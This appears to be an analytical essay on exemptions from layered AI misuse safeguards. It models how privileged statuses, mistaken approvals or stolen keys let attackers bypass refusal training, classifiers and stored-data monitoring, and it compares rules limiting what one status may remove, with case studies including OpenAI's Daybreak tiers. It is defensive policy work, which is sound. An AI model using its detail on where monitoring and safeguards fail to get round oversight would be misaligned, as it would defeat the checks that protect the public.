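In 1975, K. N. Fleming introduced a simpler way for reliability engineers to allow for shared causes. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, calls it perhaps the most widely used approach across industries. It uses beta (β), the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. For example, suppose two identical pumps each fail 1% of the time and β is 5%. The shared cause then disables both pumps 0.05% of the time, and they fail together by coincidence another 0.009% of the time. The total is about six times the 0.01% expected if the pumps failed independently.

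Engineers can estimate β from failure records, expert judgement or a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has 37 questions and gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and parts such as valves. Critics find some of the questions ambiguous and the scores rather arbitrary.

In the worked example where the status removes all three layers, it accounts for 91% of the attacks that get past everything, but only about 9% of the attacks that refusal training misses, 17% of those the classifier misses and 5% of those monitoring misses. Two of these three smaller shares fall within the standard's range. A provider that studied one layer at a time could easily dismiss the status as a minor cause of failure.

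Beta is less suitable for designing exemptions because Fleming's method assumes identical components, whereas the three layers need three different values. The method also assumes that a shared cause disables every component, so it can't describe a status that removes one layer and strengthens another. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a newer method for nuclear plants that includes the causes of failure in the calculation, much as F treats the status as a cause.

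But beta-factor calculations do show a limit to adding layers, because the term for the shared cause stays the same however engineers arrange the redundant components. In *SAGE*, Eslamimehr (2026) proves a similar result for AI safeguards. If an event with probability γ can disable every layer, the provider can't guarantee a chance of total failure below γ, no matter how many layers it adds. With full removal, γ equals q.

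Suppose the provider adds a fourth layer that misses 10% of attackers. If the status removes this layer too, F falls only from 0.01099 to 0.01010. If the layer applies to everyone, F falls to 0.00110. Even a perfect layer would leave F at 0.01 if the status removed it, so a mediocre layer that applies to everyone reduces the risk more.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives more reason for optimism about layered defences. Its simplified models suggest that small increases in the number or quality of defences may be enough to counter exponential growth in the number of independent attackers. That would help a provider only if the extra defences also applied to attackers with a privileged status.

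Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the common property that lets the root cause affect several components. For exemptions, the root cause is a mistaken approval or a stolen key, and the coupling factor is the customer status that several safeguards depend on. Better vetting makes mistaken approvals less likely. Separating the exemptions reduces the coupling, so one mistaken approval or stolen key is less likely to remove several safeguards at once.

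### Dependence among ordinary attackers

Safeguards' failures overlap even when no customer is exempt. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested AI judges that check an agent's actions before they run. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions both missed the same 5.2%. If their errors had been independent, they would both have missed about 1.1%.

If the same thing happened in the worked example, ordinary attackers might succeed five times as often, or 0.5% of the time. With full removal, F would then be 0.01495, which is about three times what it would be without the status, rather than 11 times. Privileged attackers would contribute as much to F as ordinary ones only if about one attacker in 200 held the status. This is a fair point in favour of exemptions, because a customer gains less by escaping weaker defences. But the number of extra successful attacks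 would be almost unchanged, since every privileged attacker would still get through.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured overlap in seven safeguards around two small, older open-weight models. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier than others to get answered whatever the safeguard, which Eckhardt and Lee would have called a difference in difficulty. Difficulty explained 71% of the association between safeguards on one model but only 34% on the other, so a provider can't correct for overlap using a figure from someone else's system.

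They also attacked the safeguards together. Without the strongest safeguard, a separate model that classified prompts and answers, attacks on the less resistant model succeeded 57% of the time. Combining the results of tests on each safeguard alone had predicted 47%. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the separate tests underestimated how often attacks on the combination succeeded.

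With the classifier in place, the full set let through only about 2% of attacks. An exemption from that one layer would therefore have made attackers roughly 25 times as likely to succeed, while several of the other safeguards made almost no difference. This is a serious objection to judging a status by the number of layers it removes, because removing two weak layers may do less harm than removing one strong one. Only a test of the whole system can show which status is more harmful.

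### Attackers who choose their route

The example keeps q at 1% however many layers the status removes. But a status that removes every layer is worth much more effort to an attacker than one that removes a single layer, so its q would probably be higher. Using the same q for both therefore makes the combined status look safer than it is.

Better vetting lowers F. Suppose half of all attackers try to get the status, and vetting and key security stop 98% of them. Then q is 1%, and F with full removal is 0.01099. If the checks stop 99.8%, q falls to 0.1% and F to about 0.0020. At 99.98%, F is about 0.0011, hardly more than if the status didn't exist.

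This is the best mathematical case for letting one status remove several layers. A provider that thoroughly vets a few well-known companies might keep q so low that the number of layers removed hardly matters. But the case then depends entirely on the quality of the vetting. If it stops 99% of attempts rather than 99.8%, five times as many attackers get through, and they face none of the removed layers.

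The example also overstates how much granting the exemptions separately reduces the risk, because it assumes that holding one exemption doesn't help an attacker get another. If a tenth of the attackers with one exemption used the same false evidence to get the other two, F would more than triple, from 0.00135 to about 0.0043, but would still be less than half the 0.01099 for the combined status.

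### Monitoring and time

Monitoring usually detects misuse after it has begun, so its value depends on how quickly it works. The formula doesn't account for this speed because it assumes an attacker either gets past monitoring or doesn't.

If monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting an attacker each day, detection takes 20 days on average. If an exemption reduces the daily chance to 0.5%, the average rises to 200 days. For continuing misuse, such as fraud run through a stolen account, the exemption gives the attacker about six more months.

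For an attack with a definite end, the chance of finishing undetected matters more than the average delay. The table uses the same invented rates.

| Time the attack takes | Undetected at 5% a day | Undetected at 0.5% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 99.5% |
| 14 days | 49% | 93% |
| 31 days | 20% | 86% |
| 60 days | 5% | 74% |

The 20% miss rate in the original example therefore fits an attack that takes about a month. Monitoring at either rate is nearly useless against an attack that takes a day, so removing it changes little. A customer's zero-retention agreement is more dangerous if the likely misuse is a long weapons project than a single exploit.

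The layers also depend on each other through time, because a classifier slows an attack and so gives monitoring longer to catch it. If removing the classifier shortens an attack from 31 days to five, monitoring misses 77% of privileged attackers rather than 20%, even though the monitoring itself is unchanged. F is then 0.00176 instead of 0.00119, and the covariance, which should have been zero, is positive again. A status that formally removes one layer can therefore weaken two, so the provider has to measure each rᵢ on an exempt account rather than copy pᵢ from the ordinary customer.

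### Inputs a provider could measure

A provider can easily obtain some of the inputs by counting how many customers hold each exemption and each pair of exemptions. If 2% of customers have no classifier, 2% have no monitoring, and the exemptions are unrelated, about 0.04% should have neither. If the actual figure is 1.5%, customers with one exemption usually have the other. This measures the overlap among customers rather than attackers, but the provider can use it to identify the statuses that most need testing.

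Estimating the miss rates requires test attacks. The provider can have a team attack the system from an ordinary account, then repeat the attempts from a test account with the status. It should record how often the team gets past all the layers, as well as each layer's result, because multiplying the separate results leaves out the overlap that Yang and Alotaibi and Ahmed found. Eslamimehr recommends using test attacks to estimate γ and the correlations between layers.

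The number of tests a provider needs depends on how low a failure rate it wants to claim. If monitoring catches all 90 test attacks from an exempt account, the provider can be 99% confident that it misses no more than 5% of attacks like those. Claiming a miss rate of no more than one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, according to Littlewood and colleagues. By the same arithmetic, a provider that wanted to show that vetting accepts no more than one false application in 1,000 would have to submit about 4,600 false applications of its own and see every one rejected. It is unlikely to do this for a programme with a few hundred members. The tests must also resemble real attempts, and attackers change their methods once they learn what works.

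The hardest input to estimate is q, because records of banned accounts leave out attackers whom an exemption has hidden. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, ten of whom hold a status that removes monitoring. If monitoring detects 80% of the other 990, the records will include 792 of them and possibly none of the ten, which would make q appear to be zero.

Instead of guessing q, a provider can calculate the value at which privileged attackers would contribute as much to F as ordinary ones. That value is P / (P + R), where P is an ordinary attacker's measured chance of getting past every layer and R is a privileged attacker's. In the original example, it is about one attacker in 1,000 for a status that removes all three layers, one in 21 for a status that removes only the classifier, and one in six if monitoring is also stricter. The provider can then ask whether its vetting and key security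 are good enough to keep q below that value. Few providers could produce evidence that q is below one in 1,000, but it is much easier to show that it is below one in six.

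## Setting a limit on what one status may remove

Most providers could not show that almost no attackers hold a particular status, so they need a rule that doesn't depend on knowing how many do. The simplest is the one-layer limit, which lets a status remove only one layer of safeguards.

### The argument for a one-layer limit

The argument has three premises. Safeguard layers are there to catch each other's errors. Decisions to trust a customer are sometimes wrong. If a wrong decision removes every layer, nothing is left to catch the mistake.

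Safeguards catch some of the misuse that other safeguards miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to report whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

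Providers also sometimes trust the wrong people, as when contractors used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. Vetted customers are still less dangerous than strangers on average, which is a good reason to grant a first exemption but a weaker reason to grant a second, because the provider has usually learned nothing new about the customer since the first. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic proposed to vet partners on their overall trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use. That assessment would be the same whether a partner was exempted from one safeguard or three, but a wrong approval would do much more damage with three removed.

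The internal flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms is an example of one decision that removed too much. It stopped the system from blocking flagged traffic and also from recording it.

These premises support a weaker rule than the one-layer limit. They show that one decision shouldn't remove every layer, but a status that removed two of three layers would still leave one. Justifying the one-layer limit requires a further premise about how good that remaining layer is.

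One layer may not be enough, because any single layer fails fairly often. In 2025, for example, publicly known jailbreaks defeated the refusals of most models. It also matters which layer remains. If a provider mistakenly approves a front company, stored-data monitoring can alert the provider to the mistake, but refusal training can at most block some of the company's requests.

### Four possible rules

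The one-layer limit applies to each status separately. A hospital with its own malware analysts could therefore lose two layers without either status breaking the limit, if one status reduced blocking and another gave it zero data retention (ZDR).

An account limit prevents this by letting each account lose only one layer, however many statuses it holds. The hospital would have to choose between its two exemptions.

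One practical limit is a minimum number of safeguards that must remain. For example, a provider could require that at least two of refusal training, real-time classifiers and stored-data monitoring always work on every account.

Under an equivalence rule, the provider may remove any number of layers, even all of them, if it replaces them with something equally protective.

The account limit lets an account's statuses remove at most one of the layers that protect an ordinary account, and a working minimum of two requires at least two of those layers to remain. If an ordinary account has three layers, the two rules are equivalent. But AWS keeps no data from Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, so an ordinary account there may have only two of the three. In that case, the account limit would let a status remove the classifier and leave only refusal training, but the working minimum would not.

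All three counting rules depend on what the provider counts as a layer, and there is no standard list of layers. In 2024 Anthropic planned four: access controls, classifiers on prompts and answers, slower monitoring classifiers, and jailbreak detection with a rapid response. Refusal training was not among them. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic named refusal training and the classifiers as its two main protections, and described monitoring and bounties as ways to learn that both had failed. A provider that wanted to meet a minimum number of working layers could count its prompt and answer classifiers as two layers.

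This objection is serious, but a provider can make the count less arbitrary. It can settle the list of measures before considering any particular customer, and count two measures as one if a single event would disable both. Self-assessment and refusal training, for instance, both depend on the main model, while a separate classifier does not. A prompt that gets the model to answer may also get it to judge the answer harmless, and fine-tuning could damage both abilities at once.

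Layers also differ in how much they protect, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests showed, so a limit on the number of layers a status may remove could allow the worst single exemption and forbid two trivial ones. A provider that has tested its layers well should use the results, and might decide that no status may remove its strongest layer. A numerical limit is most useful to a provider that has no such results, or whose results come from an older model.

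### One status under three names

Suppose a provider has a status called Trusted Partner, which turns off the classifier, ends stored-data monitoring and allows fine-tuning without a safety test. When someone points out that this breaks the one-layer limit, the provider replaces it with three labels, Research Partner, Private Partner and Custom Partner, that each remove one layer. The same manager grants all three on the same day, based on the same form.

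Each label now complies with the limit, but the change has not made anyone safer, because an impostor who deceives that manager still gets all three safeguards removed at once.

To prevent this, the provider has to treat labels granted by the same decision as one status. It can check whether customers can get one label without the others, and whether a different person decides on different evidence. It can also check what happens when a label is withdrawn. If the provider discovers that granting Research Partner was a mistake and nobody then reconsiders Private Partner, the two labels still rest on the same error, even if they have separate paperwork.

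A limit per account would completely prevent the trick because it applies regardless of labels. However, it would also prevent the honest hospital from getting its two unrelated exemptions.

### Precedents in computer security

Computer security has dealt with the same problem for decades. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed separation of privilege as one of eight design principles. They argued that, where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is better than one that needs a single key. Different people, programs or organisations can hold the two keys, so a single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do weapons systems that fire only if two people give the correct command.

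The one-layer limit applies the same principle to exemptions, with a separate key for each layer. It works only if different people hold the keys, and the three partner labels do not meet that condition. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principle as a guide for designers, to be applied "where feasible," and did not claim that every lock needs two keys.

Role-based access control, in which an organisation attaches permissions to job roles and then assigns people to those roles, has a more exact version. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines static separation of duty as a set of roles paired with a number n of at least 2. Nobody may hold n or more roles from the set. For example, a company could put "adds new suppliers" and "approves payments" in a set with n = 2, so that no employee could both add a fake supplier and approve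 payments to it.

If the set contains the three partner labels, n = 2 allows each customer at most one label, which is the account limit. Setting n = 3 allows any two labels but not all three. A provider can therefore make the rule stricter or looser by changing only n.

The definition leaves a loophole because it restricts roles rather than the permissions attached to them. In *On Mutually Exclusive Roles and Separation-of-Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007) distinguish the policy that no small group should hold every permission needed for a sensitive task from the role restrictions meant to enforce it. Suppose the provider later creates a fourth status, for customers who pay by invoice, and lets it end monitoring. If nobody adds that status to the set, a customer can hold it alongside Research Partner without breaking the restriction. A rule about safeguard layers would be safer, because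 it would cover every status that removes one, including any created later.

The proposed standard also includes dynamic separation of duty, which allows a person to hold conflicting roles but not to use them in the same session. This would suit the hospital, which could get reduced blocking in its malware project and zero retention in its patient-records project, as long as no project had both. Most customers with two unrelated needs could probably work this way.

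The last precedent is about records. NIST, the US standards agency, published the fifth revision of its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, in 2020. NIST explains that separation of duties, control AC-5, includes ensuring that the people who administer access controls don't also administer audit functions. Control AC-6(9) requires the organisation to log the use of privileged functions, because authorised users may misuse them and outsiders may take over those users' accounts.

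In ordinary computer security, more privilege usually brings more logging. An administrator who can read everyone's files should expect a record of every file they open. Anthropic has moved in the same direction internally. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported in August 2026 that the company had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents. Zero retention for trusted customers does the opposite, since the customers with the most freedom may leave the provider the fewest records.

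However, this precedent shows only that someone other than the privileged user should have a record. In NIST's catalogue, the organisation that grants the privilege usually keeps the log, so a bank that logs its own employees' prompts follows the same practice even if Anthropic sees none of them. The precedent supports requiring the AI provider to have a record only if the provider has misjudged the customer itself.

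### Anthropic's trusted-users clause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, set seven criteria for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One criterion required Anthropic to decide when it could give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards, and to demonstrate that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance".

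The clause did not limit how many layers Anthropic could remove for one customer. In principle, it could have removed all of them if it could show that vetting, access controls and its other measures made up for the loss. But the exemption it described in May 2025 was narrower, covering only the real-time classifiers, with continued monitoring of how trusted customers used the models.

Equivalence is hard to prove. In its safeguards report that month, Anthropic wrote that it was not feasible to make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm, and adopted a largely qualitative reading of its own standard. This was reasonable given how little anyone knew. But without a measure of how much the classifier reduced risk, nobody can show that a background check reduces it as much. A sales team that wants an important customer will find it easier to argue that a replacement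 is equivalent than to argue that two safeguards count as one.

In a footnote to the 2025 policy, Anthropic warned that giving untrusted users unmoderated access to fine-tuning might make its required tests difficult or impossible to pass. A provider should therefore assume that unmoderated fine-tuning uses up at least one exemption under any of the counting rules.

The equivalent-assurance wording no longer appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic probably removed it in February, when it rewrote the whole policy. The company now commits to keeping a group of protections at least as robust over time, though it says the details may change. The group includes access controls for trusted users who are exempt from classifiers.

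The 2025 clause compared the safeguards on a trusted user with those the user would otherwise have faced, whereas the 2026 wording compares Anthropic's protections with its earlier ones. As written, the new wording seems to let the company apply weaker safeguards to an exempt customer, provided its protections in general do not get worse.

Anthropic made the policy less specific because, when defining the safeguards needed for future models, it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid". It now prefers to focus on the argument a developer should make about the risk. For example, in its industry-wide recommendation on known types of chemical and biological weapons, it expects developers to need restrictions on what the model does, measures for quickly detecting and acting on misuse, or both, along with a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably defeat them, so one excellent layer could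 be enough.

The best argument against limiting the number of safeguards one status may remove is probably that the remaining ones may be enough. If a provider's monitoring stopped every attack in time, a status that removed both refusal training and the classifier would do little harm, and a one-layer limit would inconvenience customers with little benefit. But somebody has to judge whether the monitoring is that good, and that judgment normally falls to the company that wants to grant the exemption. An outsider needs only an afternoon to check how many safeguards a status removes, but would need test results and internal records to check an argument that the rest are enough. A provider could use a numerical limit as its normal rule and require a written argument for any exception.

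Anthropic still uses compensating controls. After incidents in outside organisations' systems, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices. These commitments may well reduce the risk, but a commitment by the exempt party is weaker than a control the provider operates, and it would do little to stop an impostor.

### A child-protection moderation team

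The rules are easier to compare when applied to real needs. Suppose a games company's moderators want a model to read and label suspicious conversations to help them find adults grooming children in its chat rooms. The prompts will contain sexual messages to children, so a classifier may block them, and the model may refuse to read them.

If only the classifier blocks the moderators' work, all four rules can accommodate them. If the model also refuses, the moderators need two layers relaxed. The account limit and the working minimum would then leave them without a tool, even though nobody doubts their purpose. The one-layer limit would allow both exemptions after two separate approvals.

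Refusing people like this obstructs honest work, and Anthropic's 2025 tests of its classifiers give some idea of how much. The classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer for 72.3% of the questions in VCT, a virology set, and 64.6% of those in another set, WMDP. According to Anthropic, neither set includes the questions most directly related to its threat model, and VCT leaves out some clearly hazardous information. Anthropic wanted broad coverage, so these blocks were not necessarily mistakes, but a virologist who asked similar questions for a living would have been blocked most of the time. Even a one-day wait for a second approval could matter to a defender in the middle of an attack.

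Often the provider can avoid the conflict by making the exemption narrower. The moderators need the model to read abusive text and return a label, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. The provider can relax the check on prompts for this one subject and keep the check on answers, which should have nothing to block. It can also limit answers to a fixed list of labels. An intruder who stole the team's key could then use the model to recognise grooming messages, which is much less useful to them than having it write some. The exemption table would still list both layers as "weakened", so the provider would have to justify the exception by showing that the protection is equivalent.

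Stored-data monitoring should stay on for this customer, because the records would show whether someone was using the account to produce abusive material. The chats are sensitive personal data about children, so the provider should tightly restrict who can read the records.

The exemption should also keep the detection of child abuse images in place. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that detects new ones. Moderators who uploaded such images for labelling could trigger reports themselves, which is a nuisance. But an exemption would let anyone with the account's key send illegal images undetected, so no customer status should remove this safeguard.

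### A bank's red team

A red team attacks its own organisation to find weaknesses before criminals do. A bank's red team needs reduced blocking to get working exploit code. Its prompts also describe exactly how to break into the bank, and the bank's rules forbid sharing them with a supplier. The hospital could put its two needs in separate projects, but the red team needs both exemptions for the same prompts.

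Under the one-layer limit, the team could get both exemptions after two separate approvals, leaving refusal training as the only one of the three layers in full operation. The limit would have made a false approval harder to obtain. Its main weakness is that it controls how a customer acquires exemptions but not what happens once the customer has them all, so it would do nothing to stop a thief with a stolen key from using whatever exemptions the account already has.

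The account limit and the working minimum would protect better against the thief, but they would require the provider to refuse the bank one of the exemptions. The bank might then do the work with an open-weight model on its own computers, where the provider has no safeguards.

Equivalent protection looks more promising. If the bank uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and the arrangement counts as "replaced" in the exemption table, then reduced blocking is the bank's only exemption, and all four rules allow it.

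Alerts about attack code would normally go to the bank's security department, which may include the red team. The red team would then receive alerts about its own work, and it would have good reason to dismiss them because its normal work sets off alerts all day. The bank should send the alerts to someone outside the team who has the list of planned exercises. That person could easily tell a scheduled attack on the bank's own test server from an attack on another bank.

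### A government on a classified network

Governments keep their most secret work on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet. The provider's ordinary monitoring staff can't read the prompts there, and the government won't let the records leave. The provider therefore seems unable to monitor stored data, so the question is which other safeguards stay.

Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for US national security agencies in June 2025. Only people who work in classified environments can use them. According to the announcement, *Claude Gov Models for U.S. National Security Customers*, the models went through the same safety testing as Anthropic's other models but refuse less when handling classified information. This may be a modest change. An ordinary model might decline to summarise a document only because it is marked secret, and training it not to do so need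 not make it more likely to help with a weapon. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether real-time classifiers or stored-data monitoring applied to these models.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026 and updated on 2 March, is more specific. It describes a deployment on the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI will not supply models without safety training or with their "guardrails off". The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own safeguards, including classifiers it can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearance will help the government, and cleared safety researchers will also be involved.

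The exemption table would therefore list refusal training and real-time classifiers as staying, at least in some form, and stored-data monitoring as "not stated". OpenAI says its design lets it verify independently that the government respects three limits, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone keeps the prompts or whether its cleared staff may read them.

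The US government's position was mainly about permitted uses. In a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, the Department of War called for models free from usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. The contract language OpenAI published lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI also claims full discretion over its safeguards. The published extracts don't settle what would happen if a classifier blocked a lawful use the department wanted.

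The public dispute with Anthropic was also about uses. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, the department agreed with OpenAI to rule out mass domestic surveillance and to require human oversight of decisions about lethal force, the same two conditions that Anthropic had in effect been blacklisted for insisting on. Such conditions are promises by the customer rather than safeguard layers, because they don't block prompts or make them visible.

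OpenAI claims that other AI companies reduced or removed their safeguards in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It made this claim while defending a controversial contract, and its statement gave no evidence. If the claim is true, those deployments would break every counting rule, and the remaining protection would be the government's own controls and the provider's right to end the contract.

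The importance of limiting what one status may remove depends on the threat. A criminal would find it very hard to pass a security clearance, enter a classified network and use a stolen key there, so the usual argument for layered safeguards is weaker. A dishonest official is a more realistic danger, and the government can watch for such misuse with its own logs. If the misuse is government policy, those logs don't help, because the customer would be investigating itself. Only safeguards that the provider controls could then help, so it matters that OpenAI can update its classifiers and that the models do not run on the government's own devices.

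The equivalence rule is hardest to apply here, since outsiders can't see the replacement controls. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required the company to document how its models met the criteria even in a partner's environment. Anthropic says it did this internally and kept the documents confidential. Under both the 2025 and 2026 versions, a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, so at least one person outside the sales team checks them.

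### Choosing between the rules

The table compares the harder version of each case. The working minimum is two layers out of three.

| Customer and need | One-layer limit | Account limit | Working minimum | Equivalence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation team: weaker classifier and refusals | Two approvals | Refused | Refused | Allowed if answers are labels and logging stays on |
| Bank's red team: weaker classifier, no records shared | Two approvals | Refused, unless monitoring is "replaced" | Refused, unless monitoring is "replaced" | Allowed if alerts go outside the team |
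| Government: no provider monitoring | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Outsiders can't judge |
| Government: no provider monitoring, weaker refusals | Two approvals | Refused | Refused | Outsiders can't judge |

The account limit and the working minimum give the most protection, but they turn away some customers who have good reasons for an exemption. The equivalence rule can accommodate all of these customers, but it depends on a judgement that the provider has an interest in getting wrong. The one-layer limit falls between these options. It is easy to check and refuses nobody outright, but it doesn't restrict the exemptions an account can accumulate.

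A workable policy could start by letting one status remove only one layer of safeguards. For each further exemption on the same account, a different person would have to approve it, and the provider would have to name the control that replaces the missing layer. This would give the moderators and the bank what they need and stop a provider from treating one status as if it were three.

The classifier and the record are the pair of safeguards that needs the most care, because the classifier limits harm and the record reveals it. Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys and NIST's separation of access from audit both support separating the decisions to relax them. A provider that can't manage the full policy could start by barring anyone who approves weaker blocking for a customer from also approving the end of that customer's monitoring.

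## Granting exemptions one at a time

A company usually applies for a status, such as trusted access for security work, and receives whatever exemptions the provider has attached to that status. A provider that wants to grant exemptions one at a time has to start with the customer's work instead, and can then reach a limited grant in six steps.

### The six steps and their costs

The provider first asks which task its safeguards are blocking. "Security research" is too vague to assess, but a reviewer can check whether the safeguards stop a malware analyst from getting an explanation of how a captured program hides from antivirus software. When security customers report an unexpected block, OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short redacted description. Applicants could supply the same details without sending the whole prompt. Collecting examples takes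 time, and a new customer may not have any yet.

Next, the provider relaxes only the layer that blocks the task. OpenAI distinguishes system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request, from refusals by the model itself. A classifier exemption doesn't change the model's refusals, and zero data retention (ZDR) affects neither the system-level measures nor the refusals. Relaxing each layer separately requires engineering work from the provider. The customer may also have to apply a second time if the model still refuses after the classifier exemption.

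The third step is to limit the exemption to named users and one project. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* describes a narrow version in a coding tool that runs Claude models. An organisation creates a group for its security team, and only that group can use the models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic did not allow ZDR for those models, so Cursor turns it off for requests to them and leaves it on for everything else, even within the same conversation. The drawback is that someone has to maintain the group, and a colleague who steps in during an emergency may not be in it.

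If the customer needs another exemption, someone other than the first approver should decide, based on evidence about the new task rather than the first approval. This takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on requests for its basic tier of cyber access in two days and for the next tier in two weeks, but high demand is delaying the longer reviews. A small provider may not have a second person who understands the work.

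The provider then adds compensating controls that do the missing layer's job. If it weakens the classifier, it can review more of the customer's stored prompts. If it stops storing prompts, it can block more strictly in real time. Login rules are no substitute for either because they mainly stop thieves. Small customers bear most of the burden. An independent researcher can buy a hardware security key, a device that proves who is logging in, but can't easily run a company-sized fleet of managed computers.

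Finally, the provider sets an end date, after which the ordinary safeguards return unless someone renews the exemption. A two-month test of a bank's network needs about two months of access. Without an end date, the provider has to notice that the work has finished, and the customer has little reason to mention it. Renewals take up reviewers' time, and an exemption that lapses during an attack could leave a defender blocked, so the provider should ask about renewal several weeks before the end date.

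### What Daybreak Blue and Red relax

Daybreak is OpenAI's range of security products. Its Trusted Access programme gives approved customers "reduced refusals", meaning fewer blocks on security work. The programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as red teaming and vulnerability research, and individuals can't apply for it.

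OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the approval process for companies. After a company fills in a form, an outside service called Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI checks its eligibility and suitability. OpenAI then confirms the approved tier, users, models and place of use. Approval for Blue does not include Red, which needs its own approval.

OpenAI says a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access, so a large contract could still help. But a small company can apply, whereas Microsoft turned away Bell's startup because it was unmanaged.

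The phrase "reduced refusals" covers changes to two layers, the guardrails around the model and the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which introduced the tiers in August, explained that Blue removed the system-level guardrails that screen security requests but left the model's own refusals in place. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. OpenAI compared the two on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits.

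| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

Removing only the guardrails made almost no difference to these requests, because the model still refused nearly all of them. This is good evidence that one remaining layer can be effective against someone who simply asks. It is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because OpenAI describes testing requests rather than jailbreaks.

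Red does not comply with a one-layer limit. One approval gives an organisation both weaker classifiers and a model with weaker refusals, so only one of the three main layers, stored-data monitoring, stays fully in place. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a classifier exemption is nearly useless to an exploit developer if the model still refuses. That is a reason to grant exploit developers both exemptions, but a second reviewer could still decide on the second one.

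OpenAI requires a further approval for its strongest security model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the model of that name on 5 November 2026, describing it as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that it went first to a small number of approved customers because of fears about what attackers could do with it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity and GPT-5.6 Cyber as High, a lower rating. Every Red organisation is eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, but turning on Red does not provide GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI does not state whether a different employee grants the further approval.

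### Turning Daybreak on

Approval takes effect only once the customer's administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or for an API project, which cannot be the organisation's default project. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must then switch on a toggle, and the standard safeguards apply while it is off. This arrangement is narrower than an earlier version of the programme, in which OpenAI wanted customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work.

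Programs that call the API choose a tier with a setting in each request. If a request to GPT-6.1 Terra omits the setting, the standard safeguards apply. Before GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI gave such a request the highest Daybreak tier available, so an older program in an enabled project may be running with weaker safeguards because its requests omit the setting.

Choosing the tier for each request mainly prevents accidents. An employee who asks an ordinary coding question gets an ordinary model, and OpenAI can see when someone deliberately asked for less blocking. Choosing per request does little to stop a thief, who can change the setting as easily as the owner can. The address list that OpenAI requires by default for GPT-6 Cyber is more useful against thieves, because the API rejects requests from networks that aren't on it. For Red, OpenAI also requires single sign-on, which routes every login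 through the customer's own system.

On GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, a Blue user normally has the standard safeguards. But if the user's organisation has approval for Red, OpenAI now allows reduced refusals on all three models when Daybreak is on for the request. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, users need Red itself to get reduced refusals.

This exception matters because GPT-6 Astra also has the Critical rating. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A manager who gave an analyst only Blue, to keep them on the lower tier, may therefore have granted more than intended. The organisation has at least passed the stricter review. However, OpenAI's onboarding guide still says Astra keeps standard safeguards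 under Blue, without mentioning the exception, so even a careful administrator could get this wrong.

### Daybreak's compensating controls

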